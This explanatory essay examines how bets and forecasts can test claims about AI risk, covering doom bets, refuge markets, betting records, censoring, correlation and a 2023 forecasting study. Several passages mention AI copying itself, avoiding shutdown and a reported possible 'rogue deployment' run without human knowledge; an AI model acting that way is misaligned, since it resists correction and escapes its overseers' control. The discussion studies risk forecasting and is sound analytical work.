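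An experiment in 2011 tested whether people who expect the world to end make financial choices that reflect that belief. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host, had announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May, followed by five months of chaos and the destruction of the Earth. For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues recruited 23 of his followers outside his Bible study meetings in the two weeks before that date. They offered each follower a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. For comparison, they made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know when.

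The median Adventist would wait for $7, but all except one of Camping's followers preferred $5 immediately to any later amount below $500. Augenblick and colleagues used the Adventists' choices to estimate ordinary impatience, which implies that a dollar in four weeks was worth about 71 cents. The typical follower must then have given the prophecy a probability of at least:

1 − 5 / (0.714 × 500) ≈ 98.6%

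The followers made these choices in private, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. Their choices support Caplan's view that sincere belief in a coming apocalypse affects financial decisions, and show that a bet can measure sincerity without measuring accuracy. But Camping's followers had an exact date less than two weeks away and hardly any doubt. Someone who thought the prophecy 50% likely, and was otherwise perfectly patient, would have accepted any later payment over $10.

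Some people who worry about AI have made smaller changes in the direction Caplan predicts. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wasn't paying into one either. But Hendrycks wanted to be financially prepared for a disaster such as an AI-enabled armed conflict, which is a reason to keep money available rather than spend it.

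*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes a compromise in which a person who sees a 30% chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before they retire saves 30% as much as they otherwise would. Others think even this cuts savings too much. When Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers in November, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, one replied that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

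A sincere pessimist might also not borrow because they don't know when the world will end. *You can't really bet on doom* describes someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030, loses, and then sees the world end in 2032. A longer loan would help, but at 10% annual interest, the borrower would owe about 2.6 times the original amount after ten years.

Lenders also worry about default. Colbourn said that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and he would have to put up more collateral than he borrowed. Other commenters on Grilo's post recount that Yudkowsky objected to prepaid bets because they also tie up more money than they provide. If a pessimist has to set aside $2 to receive $1, he could instead spend one of the two dollars he already has. Borrowing therefore helps most when it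 is unsecured, but few lenders will give an unsecured loan to someone who expects the world to end before repayment is due.

Colbourn considered offering his house as security but heard that the contract probably couldn't be enforced. Instead he offered his reputation, which he said he valued more than the money. One reader asked why anyone who expected extinction within four years would care about their reputation. Colbourn replied that this willingness to sacrifice the common good for short-term gain had put humanity in danger.

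Extra money may also be of little use to AI pessimists. *You can't really bet on doom* cites research showing that people with fatal diagnoses change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. If so, AI pessimists who don't go on a spending spree may still be sincere. Caplan could answer that dying people are often too ill to enjoy spending and want to leave money to their children, neither of which applies to a healthy person who expects everyone to die.

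A pessimist who wants to spend money on preventing the disaster has some reason to borrow it. Colbourn thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice the amount given in 2028. But people who want to influence governments need to look trustworthy, and heavy debts wouldn't help with that. They will also still owe the money if they succeed in preventing the disaster.

The lack of heavy borrowing is therefore reasonable evidence that few AI pessimists are almost certain of extinction within a few years, but it is very weak evidence against those who put the risk at 10% or who expect extinction at an unknown later date.

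### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson, the economist who joined Benjamin Moll's side of the growth bet, suggests a different solution in *Refuge Markets*. People would trade something that stays valuable until very close to a disaster, such as tickets to a refuge. Each ticket would let its holder stay on particular dates in a refuge stocked with years of food and power. If traders became more worried about those dates, the price should rise, and a holder could sell at a profit before any disaster happened.

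The price of a refuge ticket would also depend on factors such as interest rates and people's wealth. To remove these effects, Hanson's later post *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposes matching each refuge with a resort that is equally basic but offers little protection, such as a cheap airport hotel with the refuge underneath. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would then indicate the danger. Hanson's example is a $2 million shelter that could support 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

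Some tickets could be valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, such as a programme to alter the climate. If refuge tickets traded for fewer resort tickets with the programme than without it, traders would apparently expect the programme to make a serious disaster less likely. Hanson considers such comparisons a major reason to build the system.

However, the ratio is not a probability. Suppose that a month at the resort is worth $1,000, the chance of a disaster that month is 0.01%, and the refuge would raise a guest's chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. If the guest values survival at $1 million, the protection is worth:

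0.0001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $50

A refuge ticket should then cost 1.05 resort tickets. But the price would be the same if the disaster were twice as likely and the refuge half as effective.

This seriously limits how well refuge ticket prices can measure AI risk. If a hostile AI could kill everyone in the shelters too, a refuge ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket, however likely the disaster was. A low price could mean either that AI was safe or that shelters would not protect people from it. Refuge tickets work better for pandemics and nuclear wars, which some people in shelters might survive.

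One reader raised a practical objection, that governments would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson thinks prices would still be useful as long as there was a substantial chance that the refuges would honour the tickets. Because some ticket holders might not arrive in time, he would sell several tickets for each place, ranked by priority. He admits that he doesn't know how best to correct for local differences in the number of places, and that somebody would have to subsidise the system.

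Trading might not correct complacency either. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that people who overestimate the risk gradually lose money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until a disaster happens. Prices could therefore be too low for decades. The post suggests a market in near misses instead, such as laboratory accidents and conventional wars involving nuclear powers, because these happen often enough that people who err in either direction would lose money.

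### Before the money is due

The prepaid bets give no early sign that the pessimist is winning. Daniel Litt could concede to Tamay Besiroglu years early by paying him. Grilo has already paid Colbourn, so if he became convinced that Colbourn was right, he would have nothing left to pay, though he could cancel Colbourn's debt.

Until their deadlines pass, these bets are mostly evidence about the bettors. Colbourn said his main motive was to show how serious he was, and he would rather have bet against someone hostile to AI safety because that would have sent a stronger signal. One reader objected that bets are weaker evidence of belief when people accept bad odds for publicity. That is a fair reason not to treat the odds as Colbourn's exact probability, but he could have promoted his cause more cheaply by donating to PauseAI, so his willingness to owe €20,000 is still evidence that he considered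 near-term extinction a real possibility.

The number of people willing to bet is harder to interpret. Colbourn had offered to bet as much as $250,000. Several readers of Grilo's post wanted to bet against him, and one offered to stake up to six figures. By contrast, Caplan wrote that nobody after Yudkowsky and before Colbourn had tried to make the same bet with him. This difference may not mean that few people expect extinction, because a 21% return above inflation would attract almost any saver who trusted Colbourn and deter any pessimist who could borrow more cheaply.

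Colbourn's first repayment is due in January 2028, two years before the other bets end. If humanity survives until then, whether he pays will help future optimists judge how far they can trust a pessimist to repay. Grilo's calculation depended more on that trust than on the probability of extinction.

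## How much a record of settled bets can prove

If humanity survives until January 2028 and Greg Colbourn repays his debt, optimists will have one more win to cite. Some people already argue from totals of wins, most of all Bryan Caplan, who has won more than 20 public bets without losing one. A total like this can mislead if there are too few bets, if the winner picked easy ones, if the losing bets have not been settled yet, or if one event decided several results. Even a long and fair record on one kind of question may be poor evidence about another kind.

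### How many bets it takes

Suppose one forecaster is right 70% of the time in the long run and another 80%. Over 20 bets each, they would average 14 and 16 wins, but luck can reverse the order. The weaker forecaster has a 24% chance of winning 16 or more, and the stronger one has a 20% chance of winning 14 or fewer.

Statisticians usually want a test to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and to detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. By that standard, the number of independent bets it takes to tell an 80% forecaster from a 70% one is:

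*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 150

The square roots measure how much luck affects each forecaster's results, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard multipliers for 5% significance and 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the forecasters, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of bets needed. Telling a forecaster who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time would take about 640 bets.

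The public registries are much smaller than that. In early 2017, almost 15 years after its launch, Long Bets had 29 bets, and only nine had finished, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Forecasting platforms have far more questions, but often few on any one subject. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reviews 34 resolved AI questions from an earlier series. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but there were too few questions to check for bias within any category.

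Ruling out a rare disaster also takes many trials, even if the disaster never happens. If it has a 5% chance of happening in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when *n* is 59, so ruling out a 5% risk at the usual 95% confidence level takes 59 safe trials. Ruling out a 1% risk takes 299.

Kirkpatrick Sale, Paul Ehrlich, Matthew Simmons and Martin Rees each lost a bet on disaster. Even if these were a random sample of such bets, four losses would rule out only a win rate above about 53% for pessimists. (Someone with a 53% chance of winning each bet would lose four in a row about 5% of the time.) There have been no trials of AI that outperforms people at everything.

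Some rankings account for small samples. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to collect and grade tens of thousands of predictions. It ranks people by their Wilson score, which is higher for people who are accurate and have made enough predictions to show it. Tabarrok was surprised to come first, ahead of Caplan, who was more accurate but had made fewer predictions.

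A common version of the score is the lower end of a 95% range for a person's true accuracy. For someone who has been right *n* times out of *n*, it is:

*n* / (*n* + 3.84)

A perfect record of 23 predictions scores 86%, while 280 correct predictions out of 300 score 90%. The score does not account for how hard the predictions were, and Tabarrok warns that the AI sometimes counts remarks about current events as predictions.

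### Caplan's winning run

Difficulty makes an enormous difference to how impressive Caplan's record is. He had won 14 bets out of 14 by June 2017, when he wrote on Econlib (2017) that anyone with such a record "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". The statistician Andrew Gelman later put the run at 23 in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*. For a run of 24, the chance of winning every bet would be:

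| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 24 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 17 million |
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 98% | 62% |

The odds of his bets varied widely. A list that Caplan published in April 2016 includes nine wins, six of them at even odds. In two others, he bet $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a long-shot candidate, would not be the next US president, and $100 against $3 that inflation would stay at or below 5%. These two wins earned him $4 and are almost no evidence of skill. But he also won $10 from Tyler Cowen by risking $1 on a fall in unemployment, a bet that needed only a 9% chance of success to break even.

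Multiplying the nine break-even probabilities gives:

0.995 × 0.971 × 0.091 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.0014

If all the odds had been fair and the bets independent, Caplan would have had about a 1 in 730 chance of winning all nine. But a bettor who looks for overconfident opponents gets better than fair odds, so Caplan's true chance was higher.

The economist Scott Sumner tried to allow for this on Econlib when Caplan had won 20 out of 20 bets. Sumner would have expected about 16 wins, because Caplan usually took the more sensible side, and still found the result extraordinary. If the bets were independent and Caplan's average chance of winning was 80%, the chance of 20 straight wins was at most 1.2%. Sumner thought some of the wins could easily have been losses, including a 2008 bet that petrol prices would fall, which Caplan may have won only because of the fracking boom.

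Sumner also considered how many other people were trying. With tens of millions of investors in the US, a few will beat the market for 20 years by luck, but very few public intellectuals publish 20 bets. This is a good argument, though it doesn't take many bettors to produce a perfect record. If 100 people each made 20 independent bets with an 80% chance of winning, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them won every bet, and that person would attract most of the attention.

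In *Why I Win*, Caplan (2016) explains that he chooses bets by starting from long-run averages and looking for people who treat exaggeration as literal truth. Gelman thinks the trick is knowing which offers to take, and a reader of Gelman's blog pointed out that Caplan has never said how many offers he turned down. Caplan's opponents also choose whether to bet, and someone who has made a bold claim in public may prefer losing $100 to backing down.

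Choosing bets well still takes judgement, and doing so didn't make every bet safe. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left 31 days after the deadline. A reader on Econlib noted that Caplan's opponent had expected the whole union to collapse soon. The two men replaced that claim with a much more modest one while agreeing on terms, which made the bet much harder for Caplan to win.

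Caplan's method wins whenever the world carries on roughly as before, so his record is weak evidence about the chance of an upheaval. Suppose he had bet against 24 independent upheavals. He would have had a 79% chance of winning every bet if each upheaval had a 1% chance of happening, and a 29% chance if each had a 5% chance. A perfect run would therefore favour the lower risk by only 2.7 to 1.

People also avoid some of the longest bets because the money could earn more elsewhere. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes that the registry's fund grows by 3% a year and shares by 7%. A donor would then need a 73% chance of winning a ten-year bet to raise more for charity than by investing the stake in shares. Beyond about 18 years, even a donor who was certain to win would do better with shares. Long-range questions therefore produce fewer bets as well as slower results.

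### Results that can come early for only one side

Caplan's record leaves out two bets that he will probably lose, because neither will count as a loss until he concedes or its deadline passes. One is his bet with Matthew Barnett about economics exams, which runs until January 2029. In the other, he bet that the average global temperature from 2015 to 2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average from 2000 to 2014. A reader on Econlib noted in 2020 that Caplan had indicated he expected to lose the temperature bet.

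In Caplan's 20-year unemployment bet with Cowen, by contrast, Caplan could win as soon as the rate fell below 5%, which took less than three years. Cowen could not have won until September 2033.

The distortion that comes from counting only the results available so far is called censoring. It affects most bets on AI milestones, because sceptics can lose early but can win only at the deadline. Suppose that people make 100 such bets with five-year deadlines, and that the events that do happen are spread evenly over the five years:

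| Time passed | Sceptics' results if each event has a 50% chance | Sceptics' results if each event has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 losses, no wins | 4 losses, no wins |
| 2 years | 20 losses, no wins | 8 losses, no wins |
| 4 years | 40 losses, no wins | 16 losses, no wins |
| 5 years | 50 losses, 50 wins | 20 losses, 80 wins |

After two years, sceptics have lost every finished bet in both cases, even though in one of them they will eventually win four bets out of five. The win rate is useless at that point, but the number of losses is informative because twenty events in two years suggest much faster progress than eight do.

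*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that censoring can make even perfect forecasts look wrong. Lehmann simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would happen by its deadline. Until the last deadline passed, the events with known outcomes had happened more often than forecast, so the forecaster seemed to have underestimated their probabilities.

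Real forecasts have the same problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 around Ridgecrest at less than 10%. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. Nobody can fairly score the whole set of forecasts until 2038, even though this one looks like a mistake, because the areas that have stayed quiet could still have an earthquake before then.

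Lehmann found 2,018 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus with known outcomes, and only 35 of them had deadlines that had not yet passed. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for a given forecast. Lehmann proposes leaving out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened.

Censoring can reverse the apparent direction of an error. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon looked at 41 questions asking when an AI development would happen. Seven had resolved, and six of those developments had come earlier than the median forecast, which seemed to show that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Dillon then checked the full set of 41. Forecasters had given 11 developments at least a 25% chance of having happened by that time, and their probabilities implied that about six or more of the 11 should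 have happened, but only four had. If anything, the forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, though Dillon thought the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

Lehmann's rule also shrinks the record of recent AI bets. Sceptics have lost, or look likely to lose, all five milestone bets that began between 2021 and 2025. The rule excludes the exam bet and Daniel Litt's bet about mathematics papers because their deadlines are in 2029 and 2030, although Litt has already conceded. Sceptics lost the other three (Olympiad gold, the list of seven milestones and the image bet), so censoring can't explain their poor results. But three losses are weaker evidence than five, because someone with an even chance in each independent bet would lose all three 12.5% of the time and all five only 3% of the time.

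More one-sided results are possible in the coming years. In the open bets between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, Benjamin Moll and William MacAskill, and Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, only the person who expects a big change can win before the deadline.

Extinction bets have the opposite bias, and waiting won't remove it. Nobody would be left to record a win for the pessimist, so optimists will have won every settled extinction bet on record, whether the risk was one in a million or one in three.

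### When one cause decides many bets

All of these calculations assume that the bets are independent, and bets on the same technology rarely are. Let *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the results of any two bets in a set. It is 0 if the result of one gives no information about the other and 1 if they always turn out the same way. For estimating a success rate, *n* such bets are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

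*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Twenty bets with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about two:

| Correlation between each pair | What 20 bets are worth | Most that any number of bets can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Correlated bets can never count as more than 1/*ρ* independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between them, so even a correlation of 0.01 would rule out the equivalent of 150 independent bets. More bets help only if they depend on different things. Paul Christiano's dozen bets on self-driving cars had a correlation close to 1, and the re-runs of Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon used overlapping decades. If the three recent bets that sceptics lost have a correlation of 0.5, they count as one and a half independent bets.

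Nobody knows how correlated AI bets are, but even a small correlation can greatly change what their results show. Dillon also examined 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. Forecasters expected about 17 of the developments, and 11 happened. If the questions were independent, the chance of so few happening would be only 2.5%, which suggests that the forecasters were too optimistic. Dillon cautioned that a general slowdown could have affected many of the questions together. With a correlation of only 0.1, the chance would be nearly 20%.

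Dependence between questions also helps people with extreme views reach the top of rankings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who has to answer many questions about US politics in 2025. The presidential election looks like a coin toss, and most of the answers depend on it. A careful forecaster spreads the probability across both outcomes and gets a middling score. A gambler who answers every question as if one candidate will win has an even chance of an outstanding score.

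AI forecasters could be in the same position without meaning to gamble. Suppose half of them firmly expect fast progress and the other half firmly expect slow progress. Whatever happens, one half will get question after question right. Their success could reflect a single correct guess about the speed of progress rather than deep understanding.

Betting on many unrelated subjects makes the results less dependent on one another, but it also makes them weaker evidence about the bettor's judgment on any one subject. A reader of Econlib objected that Caplan's 14 wins covered many subjects, and that 14 wins on one subject would have been much more impressive. The objection is reasonable for anyone who wants to know whom to trust about that subject. Fourteen wins on AI milestones would be better evidence that a bettor will be right about the next milestone than 14 wins on elections, inflation and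 petrol prices, but the AI wins might still amount to only two or three independent results.

### From milestones to catastrophe

Someone who has been right about AI milestones might deserve more trust about catastrophe, because any estimate of the risk depends partly on timelines. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2040, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 2%. If losing several bets persuades the sceptic to raise the 20% to 60%, the overall risk triples to 6%, even with the 10% unchanged. The 10% might reasonably rise too, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to make AI safe.

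The winner of a milestone bet may also understand AI better in general. Someone who foresaw how quickly models would improve, and for the right reasons, might know more about how more capable models will behave.

The case against is that catastrophe depends on several other questions, and milestone bets don't test them. One is alignment, or whether people can make an AI system pursue the goals they intend. Another is policy, because governments or companies might stop a dangerous system in time. The last is severity, because a failure might do limited damage. Here are two invented forecasters who agree completely about timelines (each probability assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened):

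| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people by 2040 | 80% | 80% |
| Its goals conflict with human ones | 10% | 60% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 50% | 80% |
| The damage is catastrophic | 20% | 70% |
| Overall risk | 0.8% | 27% |

A milestone bet can test only the top row. If AI reaches every milestone early and both people raise their numbers in that row to 95%, their overall estimates will rise to 0.95% and 32%. The pessimist's estimate will still be about 34 times as high. Milestones can therefore change a person's estimate a lot but do almost nothing to settle the disagreement.

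How much trust should carry over depends on how likely it is that the same insight lies behind both kinds of forecast. An observer who had trusted Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky equally before the Olympiad gold medal should now be 67% confident that Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI, has the better picture of its progress. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that whoever is right about progress is also right about catastrophe, and an 80% chance that the two are unrelated. The observer's confidence in Yudkowsky's view of catastrophe should then be:

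0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 50% ≈ 53%

The 20% figure is a guess, and there is little evidence for a better one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. But a score from only 38 questions is partly luck, which would hide any modest correlation. After more questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

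Caplan's experience is a reason to expect that success at betting on some questions will carry over little to others. He argued on Econlib that a bettor needs to know only one disputed fact about the future, not a "Theory of Everything". That makes bets easier to win, but it also means a winner may understand very little beyond that fact. Relying on base rates had worked well for Caplan, but it led him to misjudge how soon an AI would pass his exams. In 2020, when his record reached 21 wins and no losses, he admitted on Econlib that none of his "superior sagacity" had let him foresee the pandemic.

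## Designing bets and forecasts that test AI risk claims

Milestone bets do little to settle disagreements about catastrophe. One remedy is to start with the long-run claim and look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds about it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would destroy humanity.

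### The search for better questions

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the two groups, each with eleven members. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

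Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for useful questions. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and wrote four more detailed ones that took about an hour. All but one had a deadline around 2030.

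For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. They give some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did. Their two possible future estimates must average 25%, so if *x* is their estimate when the event does not happen:

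0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8*x* = 25%, so *x* = 29.7%

The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is:

0.2 × (25 − 6.2) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 25) ≈ 7.5 percentage points

A forecaster's expected upward and downward revisions should cancel out, so a person who expects new evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now. One sceptic realised this during the project, after saying there was about a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They immediately raised it tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%.

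Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. If an estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the change in bits is:

*q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

In the example, the fall to 6.2% provides 0.178 bits of information and the rise to 29.7% provides 0.008. Weighted by their probabilities, they average 0.042 bits. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would provide 0.81 bits, the most that any question could, so this question provides about 5% of the maximum.

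That was typical of the best questions in the study. The median concerned participant's most valuable question was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%. These figures may be too high, because choosing each person's highest result from more than 30 quick estimates favours estimates that err upward.

### What would change each group's mind

The table gives median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the groups began with median risk estimates of 25% and 0.1%.

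| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
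| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

For each group, the most valuable question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like them would change their minds. This is reasonable if they would do so only after learning something important, but the question doesn't identify what they would have to learn.

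An alarming event can make a poor forecasting question if people think it very unlikely. A sceptic with the median answers would raise their estimate of AI risk tenfold if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But they would give that finding only a 1% chance, so they would expect the answer to move their estimate by about 0.02 percentage points on average.

Six questions were worth nothing to the median participant in either group, including the one about 4% growth. The only question with a later deadline was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in a single year by 2070. It was the most valuable question to the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum. But one concerned participant said that surviving such a year would make them less worried, because it would mean very powerful AI had arrived without killing everyone. The researchers calculated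 that the answer would probably leave the two groups further apart. Benjamin Moll and William MacAskill's bet uses the same 15% threshold for the US, so its result may have the same effect.

The question about copying and shutdown was the best at bringing people together. It promised the largest reduction in disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In one typical pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the other person at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, and if they didn't, it would shrink to about 19. Averaging the two chances the pair gave to the finding produces about 22%, so the expected gap is:

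0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%, or 1.2 points. Most of it would come if several more years passed without AI showing these abilities, because the concerned participant would become less worried. The sceptic would hardly change their view either way.

### Why views barely converged

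By the end of the project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions did not cause all of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Scientists who design tests together with their opponents also often hold on to their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

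*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, concludes that people mainly disagree about causes and predictions, not morals. This makes their views easier to test, but many of the relevant predictions are about the distant future. In the 2023 study, both the concerned group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. However, the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years.

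Probability theory also limits how much sceptics can expect any question to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, because their average future estimate would then be higher than their current one.

The study was small, and when the researchers resampled the participants, they found that the ranking of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the emphasis on extinction, which they considered about a fifth as likely as some extremely bad outcome.

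### Questions that may already have answers

One question in the study asked whether AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030. Eligible problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, and AI only had to provide key pieces of the solution. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude appears to qualify. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers was supposed to decide, but it does not seem to have announced a ruling.

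The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics by 2 to 1. It should not change anyone's view of the risk much, because the median estimates of the risk if it happened were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as their final estimates.

The question about copying and shutdown remains open. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing. This does not meet the question's terms, which require evidence that AI can plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But anyone who put the chance of a yes at 1% in 2023 should probably raise it now.

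### Several thresholds and dates

A good question can still make a poor bet if it has only one threshold. Suppose two people give these chances that US output per person will grow by at least the stated amount in some year before 2034:

| Growth in one year | Expects gradual change | Expects rapid change |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 80% |
| 7% | 10% | 55% |
| 10% | 4% | 40% |
| 15% | 2% | 30% |

If growth peaks at 8%, the person who expects gradual change wins a bet at the 15% threshold. They gave a 98% chance that growth would stay below 15%, and the person who expects rapid change gave 70%, so the bet's result favours the gradual view by 1.4 to 1. But the person who expects gradual change gave only a 6% chance to a peak between 7% and 10%, while the other gave it 15%. The full set of forecasts therefore favours the rapid view by 2.5 to 1.

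Bets with several deadlines show whether someone was wrong by one year or twenty. They also let sceptics win something every few years, so early results are less one-sided. But they add little independent evidence, because the results for different deadlines are closely correlated.

### Conditional bets and promised updates

People who agree about when powerful AI will arrive but disagree about how dangerous it will be could make a conditional bet. For example, they could bet on whether an AI will cause 10,000 deaths within two years of passing a certain test, and return the stakes if no AI passes the test by 2030. This separates severity from timing, but the bet provides no evidence if the condition is not met.

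Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. Someone might say that AI would be more dangerous if the US passed strict regulations because they think only a serious scare would persuade politicians to act. Readers could mistake this for a claim that regulation causes harm. Two people can also imagine different events when they answer the same question. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture one that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture one that only technically meets the definition. Forecasters should explain which situation they have in mind.

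Bettors can also say in advance how the result would change their minds, as Paul Christiano did before the Olympiad result. This makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss afterwards. The participants in the 2023 study have in effect done this for dozens of questions, so in 2030 researchers could check whether their views changed as they said they would. The check will be imperfect because many other events may also have changed their views by then.

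### Escrow and neutral judges

In escrow, a neutral person or company holds both stakes until the bet ends, which removes most of the risk that the loser won't pay. The holder could invest the money so that the bettors don't give up years of returns. But escrow doesn't suit a prepaid extinction bet, in which the pessimist needs to spend the money before the deadline. A guarantor who promised to pay if the pessimist defaulted would be more useful, but would probably charge a lot.

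Bettors should also choose judges at the start, which Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did not do. Bettors could name replacement judges, pay all judges the same amount regardless of their decision, and let them split the stakes when the answer is unclear.

The 2023 study shows how hard it is to keep the judging neutral. For a question about US regulation, the organisers planned a judging panel with equal numbers of forecasters recommended by each group. But the concerned group would choose all the experts who decided whether anyone had solved alignment. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants' answers to that question may partly reflect how much they trust those experts. Even a balanced panel can only apply the written terms, so it can't fix a question that tests the wrong thing.

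### When the truth will come too late

Questions about 2100 will resolve too late for organisers to pay today's forecasters for accuracy. Organisers can instead use reciprocal scoring, which scores each group of forecasters now on how well it predicts another group's median estimate. If everyone expects the other group to be careful and well informed, their best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer and report it.

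The method fails if forecasters expect the other group to be wrong. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% but knows that the other group's median is 0.12% will score best by writing 0.12%. The groups in the 2023 study understood each other well, so they could probably have earned excellent scores without moving closer to agreement. The method therefore can't show who is right, though it does give people a reason to understand their opponents.

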